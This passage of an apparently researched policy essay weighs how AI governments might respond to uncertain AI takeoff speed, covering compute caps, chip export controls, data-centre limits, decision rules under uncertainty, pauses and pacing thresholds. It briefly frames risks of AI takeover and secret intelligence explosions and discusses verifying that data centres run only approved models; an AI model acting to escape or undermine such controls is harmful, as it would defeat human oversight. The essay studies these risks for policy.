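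Ord attributes this shift to disappointing gains from larger training runs, perhaps because companies were running short of good data. The thresholds probably didn't cause it, because the legal duties are too light to make many companies shrink a model to avoid them. Ord would adjust thresholds rather than abandon them, because the most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute. The EU can also designate a model based on its capabilities, which California can't do under SB 53.

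Takeoff could be slower if AI models need a lot of compute to run. If a model needs 100 times the compute for each task, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips, so the first AI able to do human-level research might cost more than human researchers. A limit on chips would then restrict the research AIs can do as well as the training of new models.

Ord also describes a way around this. A developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way and within 36 hours surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. As of October 2025, Ord hadn't seen a laboratory use the method successfully on language models. If one did, a stock of chips that looked too small for a fast takeoff might be enough.

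A training cap also has to come early, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model able to automate AI research can improve algorithms through inference alone, which a cap on training doesn't prevent. He thinks governments would probably also need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

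### Does scarce compute speed up algorithms or starve them?

The argument that caps barely affect algorithmic research rests largely on an earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett catalogued 36 training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for each original paper. About half would have been possible on eight H100 GPUs. The Transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight older GPUs.

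These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and whatever the closed companies discovered. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. On current trends, the typical innovation in 2028 would take around 1,000 H100s. A cap could therefore have much more effect now than in 2017, when it would have had little.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review by a University of Chicago team that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The review found that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an advance can take little compute to invent but a lot to benefit from fully. Researchers could have invented the Transformer under a strict compute cap, but they would have gained far less from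 it and might not have noticed how good it was.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour replaces compute, using 27 yearly observations of four AI companies. If experiments of any size are useful, they estimate an elasticity of about 2.6, so more researchers could largely make up for scarce chips. If experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models, the elasticity is roughly zero, and scarce chips would almost completely hold up progress. The data are too crude to show which estimate is right. For example, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training.

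In their second version, a cap on training runs could speed up the search for algorithms that work at the permitted scale. That version focuses on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the size of its largest training run. If a cap fixes the size of that run while chips keep doubling every six months, the company can run 16 times as many full-size experiments after two years. A limit on the chips themselves wouldn't have this effect, so the argument that scarcity slows research supports limiting chips much more than limiting training runs.

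But a cap would speed up AI overall only if it boosted algorithmic progress a great deal. Suppose that without a cap, training compute would grow fourfold a year and algorithms would become ten times as efficient, which together are worth a 40-fold increase in compute. If the cap stopped compute growth, algorithms would have to improve 40-fold a year to compensate, or 5.3 doublings instead of 3.3. Barnett considers it plausible that scarcity would steer researchers towards innovations that need less compute, but doesn't measure the effect. A cap is more likely to slow AI, though by less than its designers hope, than to speed it up.

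The exception is a cap that ends suddenly. Developers who had found algorithms that work better with more compute could gain far more from them as soon as the cap was gone. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that triples efficiency at today's scale but improves it 100-fold with more compute.

### Export controls and China's response

US restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them are the nearest thing to a real test of scarcity. In January 2026 the US government loosened the rules and began considering applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 chip, but in November it tightened the rules on renting chips remotely. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets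 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, so it is too early to see results.

China's AI hardware is behind America's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The site is one of China's largest, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 7% of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch inferred the Horinger figure from satellite images of cooling equipment and from Huawei's chip sales, and identifies chips rather than electricity as China's bottleneck. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Huawei's for the same power.

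Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Huawei is also less independent than its present output suggests. In April, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reported that much of that output still relied on parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that Huawei had stockpiled before the controls tightened.

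Chinese developers also rent compute abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports IFP's estimate that China's total compute will rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of it on US-designed chips. Rented foreign capacity accounts for about 1 million now and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These figures suggest that the controls have not yet made China independent of American hardware.

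It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. The United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but part of that gap may come from higher spending. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American technology companies would invest $764 billion in 2026, more than seven times the $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they wanted, so the controls could explain some of the spending gap too.

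The evidence that scarcity made Chinese algorithms better is weaker still. China's best models trail by about 6.5 months, far less than a 16-fold gap might suggest. But Heffernan also reports IFP's estimate that the lag would be about 13 months without distillation, so copying American models closes roughly half of it. Copying would be attractive even without controls, because it is cheaper than inventing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* plausibly links China's changing chip supply to its compute-efficient open models, but labs could also build such models because low prices win customers. Scarcity may not be needed to explain how quickly DeepSeek approached OpenAI's first reasoning model either, since Epoch AI finds that speed unsurprising if software everywhere improves several times over each year.

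Nobody can observe how AI in China would have developed with free access to chips. The evidence supports the claim that chip controls restrict China's hardware, but there is so far little reason to think they have sped up its algorithmic progress.

Copying also limits what the controls can achieve. In Gan's two-country model, most of the follower's early progress comes from copying, so halving its compute would slow the follower by only about 6% at first. The effect would be larger if the leader paused, because the follower would have less to copy.

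### Why export controls could help or harm

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an essay for AI Futures Project, Marsh lists export controls among the policies whose overall effect is unclear, and says opinions within the group vary. Controls on chips deny China compute, which is useful if powerful AI arrives soon. But they also encourage smuggling, which would make a later treaty harder to verify, and push China to build its own supply chain, which would weaken later controls. Marsh finds controls on chipmaking equipment somewhat more promising because they delay that supply chain, though in the long run they might strengthen China's own equipment makers more than chip controls would.

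A stronger American position could also either help or hinder diplomacy, which is Marsh's concern. It might make a reluctant China willing to negotiate. But if both governments already wanted a deal, the United States might instead decide that racing was safe enough without one.

The benefits of chip controls arrive quickly and most of the drawbacks build up over years, so the controls look best if takeoff is early and fast. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more AI compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028. In a one-year takeoff starting soon, those chips would matter far more than any factory China might build in response to controls. Over a five-year takeoff, the factories could matter more, and so could hidden chips if the United States and China wanted a treaty. A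 general freeze on compute, by contrast, has the most effect in a slow takeoff.

### Limits on data-centre construction

A ban on new data centres takes time to have any effect if it lets builders finish those already under construction. At Horinger, buildings have taken about two years on average from the first work on the shell to full operation. A one-year takeoff could be over before the ban reduced the supply of chips.

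The leading developers could also keep increasing their compute without new buildings, by outbidding other users for existing capacity or replacing old chips with better ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that most AI compute belongs to or serves others, and that the leading developers' share is increasing. Epoch AI expects the power available to OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about 2.5- to 3-fold in 2026 and their compute about fourfold, which implies that better chips alone add perhaps 30% to 60% to their compute a year.

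A construction limit also doesn't control how companies use their existing chips. Suppose a company's compute stops growing when takeoff begins, and the company moves half the compute that serves its customers into capability research. In Gan's model, a takeoff that would have taken nine months then takes 9.8, so the shift cancels most of the delay from the limit. A 36-month takeoff still stretches to more than eight years. If the main worry is a fast takeoff, a construction limit needs an accompanying rule about how companies use their chips, or it will mostly reduce the compute available to customers.

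### Security against visibility

Marsh is also unsure about data centres built to SL5, a security standard meant to withstand attacks by foreign states. They would greatly reduce the risk of a rival stealing a model. But they would also hide progress, which would make a secret intelligence explosion more likely. As Marsh puts it, "bad security is kind of like transparency". They might also speed up the race, because a company has more reason to hurry to build its next model if it doesn't expect the model to be stolen.

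Theft and secrecy are both most dangerous in a fast takeoff, because a stolen model gives a larger advantage and outsiders' information goes out of date faster.

Theft is a poor substitute for disclosure, though, because a foreign intelligence service that copies a model has no reason to tell legislators or safety researchers what it found. The theft may reassure the rival government that it isn't about to be overtaken, which could matter a great deal in a tense race, but it also gives that government the model. Inspectors and mandatory reports can provide the information without handing over the weights. Ord thinks it would be very valuable to make companies disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term. A government that pays for or requires secure data centres could make such disclosure a condition from the start.

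## Choosing a policy when the speed is unknown

Even if every company disclosed its progress, a government would have to choose most of its policies before it knew how fast takeoff would be. It can do this without a precise forecast, because for each policy it only needs to judge whether the probability of a fast takeoff is above or below a threshold that depends on the policy's effects at each speed.

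### The break-even probability

Suppose a policy lowers the risk of catastrophe by b percentage points in a slow takeoff and raises it by h points in a fast one. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, then

expected change in risk = p × h − (1 − p) × b

The policy is worth adopting if this is negative, which means that

p < b ÷ (b + h)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose b is 4 points and h is 12. The break-even probability is then 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. The policy cuts the expected risk by 0.8 points if the probability of a fast takeoff is 20%, and raises it by 0.8 points if that probability is 30%.

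Officials who put the probability at 5% and at 20% can therefore both support the policy without agreeing on an estimate, but officials at 20% and 30% would reach different decisions. They may also disagree about the policy's effects, though the break-even probability depends only on the ratio of the harm h to the benefit b. If the harm equals the benefit, the break-even probability is 50%, and if the harm is nine times as large, it is 10%. Nobody has measured b or h for a real AI policy, so this ratio can be as uncertain as the speed of takeoff.

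Considering only two speeds is also a simplification. Suppose a slow takeoff has a probability of 60%, a fast one 20% and an 18-month one 20%. The example policy's effects in the slow and fast cases then cancel out, so the decision depends entirely on its effect in the 18-month case.

### When the policy changes the speed

The formula so far assumes that the policy leaves the speed of takeoff alone. If it raises the probability of a fast takeoff from p to q, then

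change in risk = (q − p) × (f − s) − (1 − q) × b + q × h

where s and f are the risks without the policy in a slow and a fast takeoff. The first term is the cost of making a fast takeoff more likely, and the others are the policy's effects at each speed, weighted by the new probabilities.

Suppose s is 10% and f is 60%, which are again invented numbers, and the policy raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 25%. The last two terms cancel out and the first adds 2.5 points, so the policy that looked mildly useful is now clearly harmful.

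The policy's effect on overall risk has three parts. In 75% of cases, takeoff is slow with or without the policy, and these cases lower the overall risk by 3 percentage points. In 20%, takeoff is fast either way, which adds 2.4 points. In the remaining 5%, the policy turns a slow takeoff into a fast one and raises the risk from 10% to 72%. This adds 3.1 points to the overall risk, more than the policy removes in the cases where takeoff is slow either way.

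| Effect on the probability of a fast takeoff | Change in risk if that probability starts at 20% | Break-even starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 5 points | −4.1 points | 46% |
| None | −0.8 points | 25% |
| Raises it by 5 points | +2.5 points | 4% |

An increase of 1.2 points, from 20% to 21.2%, is enough to cancel the original benefit. No forecaster could detect a change that small. So for a policy with modest benefits, asking whether it speeds up or slows down takeoff is more useful than refining the estimate of p.

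The same formula applies to a pause that lowers risk at both speeds but lets compute accumulate. If the pause cuts risk by 4 percentage points in a slow takeoff and 2 in a fast one, but raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 30%, it increases overall risk by 1.6 points.

These figures probably overstate the danger of small changes in speed. A policy that shortened takeoff from 13 months to 11 might move takeoff from one category to another, but it wouldn't raise the risk by 50 points. The calculation is fair only if the policy greatly changes the speed in the cases it affects.

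### Planning for the likelier speed

If the probability of a fast takeoff is 40%, a government that planned only for the more likely slow takeoff would adopt the original example policy and expect it to cut risk by 4 points. On average, the policy would instead raise risk by 2.4 points. The government would make this mistake whenever the probability of a fast takeoff was between 25% and 50%.

Ord describes the same error about dates in *Broad Timelines*. One of Kokotajlo's forecasts implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but someone who planned only for that term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability. Ord also criticises officials who use uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date they like. He compares them to a mayor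 who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Some people go to the other extreme and concentrate on the most dangerous case. This can be right when they are deciding where to put money or effort. Suppose one plan would cut risk by 5 points if takeoff is fast, and another would cut it by 1 point if takeoff is slow. With a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, the first plan cuts expected risk by 1.0 point and the second by 0.8, so the fast-takeoff plan is better. But at that probability, it is better only if its effect in a fast takeoff is more than four times the other plan's effect in a slow one. If a fast takeoff would be catastrophic whatever anyone did, preparing for it would deserve no effort.

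Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies this reasoning to the date when AI research becomes fully automated. Early dates seem to deserve extra weight because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Later dates give people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. The paper also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came around 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because early automation carries a greater risk that a few people seize extreme power. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth less if automation comes early. The paper tentatively concludes that researchers and policymakers who can act immediately should focus on early dates, and funders on somewhat later ones.

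These are rough guesses about dates, and they apply to speed only if an earlier takeoff would also be faster. Forethought thinks it would, partly because AI will probably automate software improvement, the quickest feedback loop, before it automates chip design and production. Kokotajlo, however, suspects that accumulated compute would make a late takeoff extremely fast.

A government using the break-even formula shouldn't add extra weight for importance. In the example, h is already three times b because a fast takeoff makes the policy's mistakes more harmful. Raising p as well would count the same danger twice.

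### Regret and robustness

Expected value requires a probability, and current forecasts of takeoff speed could justify one on either side of 25%. Minimax regret avoids the need to choose. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) defines regret as the difference between the outcome someone gets and the best outcome they could have had. The method picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the policy has no effect on speed, the example gives:

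| | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Don't adopt | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Minimax regret therefore rejects the policy, while expected value at a 20% probability accepts it. With two options and two speeds, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value with a 50% probability for each speed. So it in effect assumes a probability, and it is a poor guide for anyone with good evidence that a fast takeoff is unlikely.

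Minimax regret gives a more useful answer if the government can adopt a weaker version of the policy. Suppose the policy's effects are proportional to its strength. At a quarter of full strength, the regret is 3 points at either speed, which is the lowest possible maximum regret. Maximizing expected value never recommends a partial version here, because if the quarter-strength policy has positive expected value, the full policy has four times as much.

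Whether the government should choose the compromise depends on the other options. If it can choose only between doing nothing and the quarter-strength policy, the largest regret is 1 for doing nothing and 3 for the quarter-strength policy, so it should do nothing. If someone then proposes the full-strength policy, the largest regret from doing nothing rises to 4, and the government should choose the quarter-strength policy instead. It is odd that, under this method, a proposal nobody adopts can change which law is chosen.

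Minimax regret doesn't always favour inaction either. The climate paper built 100 models from published work, averaged over the uncertain numbers within each one, and compared regret across them, which favoured faster emissions cuts. A government could do the same for AI, using some models where compute is a severe bottleneck and others where it isn't. It would average over the uncertain numbers within each model and use regret only to handle the disagreement between models.

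Robust decision-making starts from a proposed policy and looks for the conditions in which it fails. It belongs to a family of methods for deep uncertainty, in which experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. Its goal, according to Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, is to improve decisions rather than predictions. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes running AI policies through thousands of scenarios in this way. Fifteen are enough to show how it works. The table gives the example policy's effect on risk, in points, for different starting probabilities of a fast takeoff:

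| Increase in that probability due to the policy | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.2 | −2.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| 2 points | −1.9 | −1.1 | +0.5 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| 5 points | +0.1 | +0.9 | +2.5 | +4.1 | +5.7 |

The policy adds risk in ten of the fifteen cases, but this doesn't mean it has a two-thirds probability of doing harm, because the count depends on which cases the analyst included. The bottom row is more informative because it shows that if the policy makes a fast takeoff 5 percentage points more likely, it does harm even when a fast takeoff was very unlikely to begin with.

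The next step is to amend the policy to fix its weakness. Suppose the amended version has no effect on speed, cuts risk by 3 points in a slow takeoff and adds 6 in a fast one. Its break-even probability is 33%, so it adds risk only in the last column, and by just 0.6 points. At a 20% probability of a fast takeoff, it cuts risk by 1.2 points, more than the original does. Minimax regret still favors doing nothing, because the amended policy's largest regret is 6 points.

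Robust decision-making is the most useful of the three methods when officials can still change the policy, since it shows them what to change. Someone still has to judge which scenarios to include and how many failures are acceptable. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts, officials and the public to work through such questions together. That could help with the gridlock that *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes among people who can't agree on assumptions. The discussions would take months, so a government would have to hold them before takeoff begins.

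### When to wait for evidence

Better evidence about speed is valuable only if it could change the decision. At a 20% probability, immediately adopting the original example policy cuts risk by 0.8 points. If the government could learn the speed for certain first, it would adopt the policy only in a slow takeoff and cut risk by 3.2 points on average. Learning the speed first is therefore worth an extra 2.4 points, three times the reduction from adopting the policy immediately.

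A test that identified the speed correctly 80% of the time would still be worth about 1.3 points. One that was right 57% of the time or less would be worth nothing, because the government would adopt the policy whatever the result.

Waiting usually causes some loss as well. With the 80% test, waiting is better than acting now as long as that loss is less than half of the policy's benefit in a slow takeoff. The loss would probably be that small in a five-year takeoff if the test result came within the first year.

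Waiting is much worse for a policy that helps in a fast takeoff, because evidence of a fast takeoff, unlike evidence of a slow one, mostly arrives too late to be useful. In the reverse of the earlier example, the policy cuts risk by 12 points if takeoff is fast and adds 4 if it is slow. If the probability of a fast takeoff is 30%, adopting the policy now cuts expected risk by 0.8 points. But the fastest path in the earlier table of doublings becomes recognisable only after about nine months, with four months left. If a legislature then needs three months to act, and the policy has time to cut risk by only 1 point, waiting cuts expected risk by 0.3 points.

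Ord makes the same point about the arrival of transformative AI. He expects the uncertainty to last until only knee-jerk responses are possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends funding measures that are useful in many scenarios, such as evaluation standards and monitoring, but concedes that many preparations may not be ready in time if AI advances on the shortest credible schedule. A reply to *Broad Timelines* argues that work aimed at early AI generally stays useful if AI comes late, while work that assumes a late arrival is less likely to help if AI comes early. If that also holds for speed, a government should usually prepare for a fast takeoff first.

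The example leaves out a drawback of acting early. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. A false alarm could therefore waste the first policy and reduce the benefit of the next.

A government can also hold back the technology itself while people learn about it. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the possible damage is large, a faster-growing technology should, after a certain point in time, be adopted more slowly, even though delaying it gives up more. Such a technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful, and its long-run benefits are so great that a short delay barely reduces them. However, their model weighs society's output over an endless future and leaves out people who would die during the delay.

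### Speed limits that adjust

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) recommends a rule that lets people learn while the technology advances. In the paper's model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can't scale back down. Scaling up teaches people about the technology but may do permanent harm. Waiting can also teach them about it but delays the benefits. The firm captures more of the gains than society does, or bears less of the harm, so it is willing to take more risk. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how much risk it will accept.

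An adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may go in each period. The firm pays no tax below the cap and can't exceed it. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it were running the technology itself, and revises it as it learns more.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees society a better expected result in the worst case than the cap. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator can't do better than choose the path itself, and the cap achieves the same result. If the firm knows more, it may go slower than the cap allows. But a firm that is more willing than society to take risks would slow down only for reasons that would also persuade society, so its caution can't leave society worse off.

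They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that has that guarantee and never gives a regulator good reason to replace it later. A regulator could easily have good reason to replace a pause that ends on a fixed date, because AI may look more dangerous on that date than anyone expected. Both results still hold if people can make a harmful technology safe over time, even if that becomes harder as the technology scales up. For a regulator that learns nothing along the way, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, supports a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota. It also finds that rules without such a guarantee can do extremely badly in the worst case.

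A speed limit is attractive for AI because it can slow a fast takeoff that nobody predicted. Suppose a limit stretches any takeoff to at least 24 months. It would have no effect on a 36-month takeoff and would add 18 months to a six-month one.

The proof doesn't show that such a limit is safe at every speed, though. Its guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm, but the regulator must still estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful and how quickly it will find out. If these estimates are wrong, the cap will be too high or too low. If an unrestricted takeoff would last six months, a regulator that reviews the cap every three months could revise it only once or twice in that time.

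The model also leaves out rival firms and countries. An 18-month delay is longer than China's estimated catch-up time of about a year, so a strict limit could let China take the lead in the case the limit was meant for. The model also omits the overhang that could build up while the limit is in place.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, and that AI may still be some distance from needing any limit.

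*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies similar worst-case reasoning to safety research. Gan requires a regulator's promise to hold at every level of safety productivity that the regulator can't rule out, so one pessimistic possibility can make a promise impossible to give. Gan also points out that every rule leaves something free to vary. Fixed shares of compute make the dates predictable but let the danger vary. A ceiling on monthly danger lets the dates vary instead, which may be the more dangerous choice if a rival is close behind.

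### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom's timing paper, which counts only people alive today, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then gives people more expected years than never launching if

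(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Few people propose never building it, so the more relevant question is how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk of extinction starts at 50%, the formula in Bostrom's simplest timing model gives these waits:

| Fall in the risk each year, as a share of what remains | Best wait |
|---|---|
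| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only if safety research is moderately effective. If the research barely works, people die during the wait for little gain in safety, and if it works very well, it is finished soon and a long wait is unnecessary.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study. Bostrom assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He therefore favours a short pause just before full release, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Unlike a pause set for a fixed date, one that begins at a level of capability doesn't depend on a forecast of speed, but someone has to recognise the right moment and be able to stop there. In a fast takeoff, a rival could build something much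 stronger during the most productive weeks of safety research.

Bostrom also adds safety tests. The decision-maker starts with seven equally likely values for the risk, all between 1% and 99%, with an average of 50%. A system is as likely to fail each test as it is to cause a catastrophe. By itself, one pass lowers the average to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then a rule for launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom says the rule's value depends on whether the people in charge would really base their decision on the results.

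The most serious objections are to what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that it excludes future generations and most of what living people care about beyond their own well-being. He doubts that many would accept even a 1% chance of extinction in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he dreads policymakers using the paper as a guide.

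Other readers objected that some outcomes would be worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. They also objected that the main results leave out the chance of extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this moral view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments usually act on even narrower concerns. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

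Whether a government should adopt a policy can depend on whose interests it counts. Suppose the original example policy also delays superintelligence by a year at either speed. With Bostrom's death rates, the delay harms people alive today about as much as 2.2 extra points of risk would in a slow takeoff. For them, the policy's benefit falls from 4 points to about 1.8, and its break-even probability falls from 25% to about 12%. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 20%, a government that cares only about people now alive should reject the policy, while one that cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival should adopt it.

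## Policies designed to work at either speed

A government that can't decide how likely a fast takeoff is can look for policies whose value depends less on speed. Some are preparations that would be useful at any speed, such as hiring people who understand AI. Others are rules that take effect when a stated event occurs, so officials don't have to forecast when it will happen. Either way, the government has to respond before the takeoff ends, and a six-month takeoff leaves very little time.

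### Response time and takeoff time

A government's response to a warning sign has three stages: detection, decision and enforcement. Detection can take months. METR published its judgement that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's warning line nearly four months after the date it was assessing. The decision can take longer if it requires a new law. A year would be quick for Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026). Enforcement can then add a further delay. New York's RAISE Act takes effect nine months after the governor signed the final version.

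These figures make up the first row of the table. The other rows are guesses at what preparation could achieve, in months.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 4 | 12 | 9 | 25 |
| Expert agency, but Congress still has to pass a law | 1 | 12 | 2 | 15 |
| Expert agency that already has the power to act | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Automatic rule already in force | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

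The time available depends on how capable AI is when the warning sign appears. For a developer that nobody slows down, the formulas in Gan's single-developer model leave this many months until the end of takeoff:

| Capability when the sign appears | 6-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 5-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of takeoff | 6 | 18 | 60 |
| A tenth of the way up the scale | 4.4 | 12 | 24 |
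| Halfway up the scale | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.6 |

Only the automatic rule acts in time in every case. An unprepared government acts in time only if takeoff lasts five years and the sign appears at the start. If the sign appears a tenth of the way up the scale in a five-year takeoff, the law takes effect about a month after takeoff has ended. An agency with standing powers could act with 13 months left in an 18-month takeoff, but with one month left at best in a six-month takeoff.

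A trigger set halfway up the scale is nearly useless at any speed, because progress accelerates so much that even a five-year takeoff has less than five months left by then. But an early trigger also applies in slow takeoffs, where a restriction may be unnecessary. A trigger based on the pace of progress would avoid this problem, but fast and slow takeoffs look alike for months. The best compromise is probably to set an early trigger for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, and to hold back stronger ones until there is more evidence.

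There may also be little time to pass a law. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that AI Futures Project's median forecast for top-expert AI is July 2027. ronbodkin's version of the model gives February 2029, because it assumes that AI improves more slowly at judging whether an experimental result will matter in practice. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If Congress started work on a bill that month, and the law took 12 months to pass and nine to take effect, it would be in force by October 2028, four months before the later forecast date and 15 months after the earlier one.

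### Building capacity before regulating

Winter and Bullock would regulate little for now and spend heavily on building the government's ability to regulate well later. They expect it to take years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. They think almost any expense to taxpayers would be justified, even for a measure with a 95% chance of being useless. Their proposals include reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, and a "reserve corps" of outside experts for emergencies.

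They also want definitions that an agency can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, so legislators would have needed a new bill to cover it.

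Most of these measures speed up detection and enforcement but leave the decision, the slowest stage, until later. They would cut the response time from about 25 months to 15, which is fast enough for a five-year takeoff, barely fast enough for an 18-month one and much too slow for a six-month one. Winter and Bullock mention "if-then" rules, which a legislature passes in advance and which apply only once a stated condition is met. Those could cut the response time to between one and five months, but the essay covers them briefly and doesn't propose any conditions.

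They understandably left emergency powers off their list, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They think the US government is already misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. As safeguards, they suggest oversight by elected politicians and a ban on officials using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

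An if-then rule is less open to abuse than a general emergency power, because the legislature chooses both the condition and the response. But someone still has to declare that the condition has been met, and a government could pressure that person.

Marsh is more confident about two other priorities than about export controls: making the US government aware of what AI companies are doing, and preparing for an agreement with China. For the first, he proposes a small joint committee of Congress, perhaps limited to two years, that could subpoena company leaders and handle classified information. For the second, he wants a registry of AI chips, which the government could start building using its existing legal powers and satellite and other intelligence. He also wants a tested method of converting data centres so that they can run only approved models.

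None of this needs a trigger. Marsh would start now because every year adds chips that inspectors would have to trace, and because China is building its own supply chain. Under his suggested first agreement, the two countries would share information about their progress and verify what happens in each other's large data centres, without limiting development. The White House has since taken a small step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

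The data-centre conversion would require an agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, and fitting the equipment across the country would probably take months even with a finished design. That delay would be acceptable in a five-year takeoff and perhaps in an 18-month one. In a six-month takeoff, the conversion would be useful only if most large data centres already had the equipment or could switch quickly, which is why Marsh wants new ones built ready for conversion.

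Marsh concedes that a more capable government might also pass worse rules or try to take control of the industry. He considers this a minor drawback because he thinks much of the danger of concentrated power comes from company leaders acting in secret.

### Thresholds for pacing

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers wanted to be able to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they didn't want a pause. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, while OpenAI argued that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace.

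IFP found evidence for the letter's claim that companies are getting closer to fully automating AI research. It found that the other two claims, that full automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, rest more on qualitative arguments. IFP still thinks the government should prepare, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

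IFP proposes a conditional version of pacing, in which officials and companies would agree in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have reason to move compute and staff to safer uses. IFP hopes concrete thresholds could help people with different forecasts to compromise.

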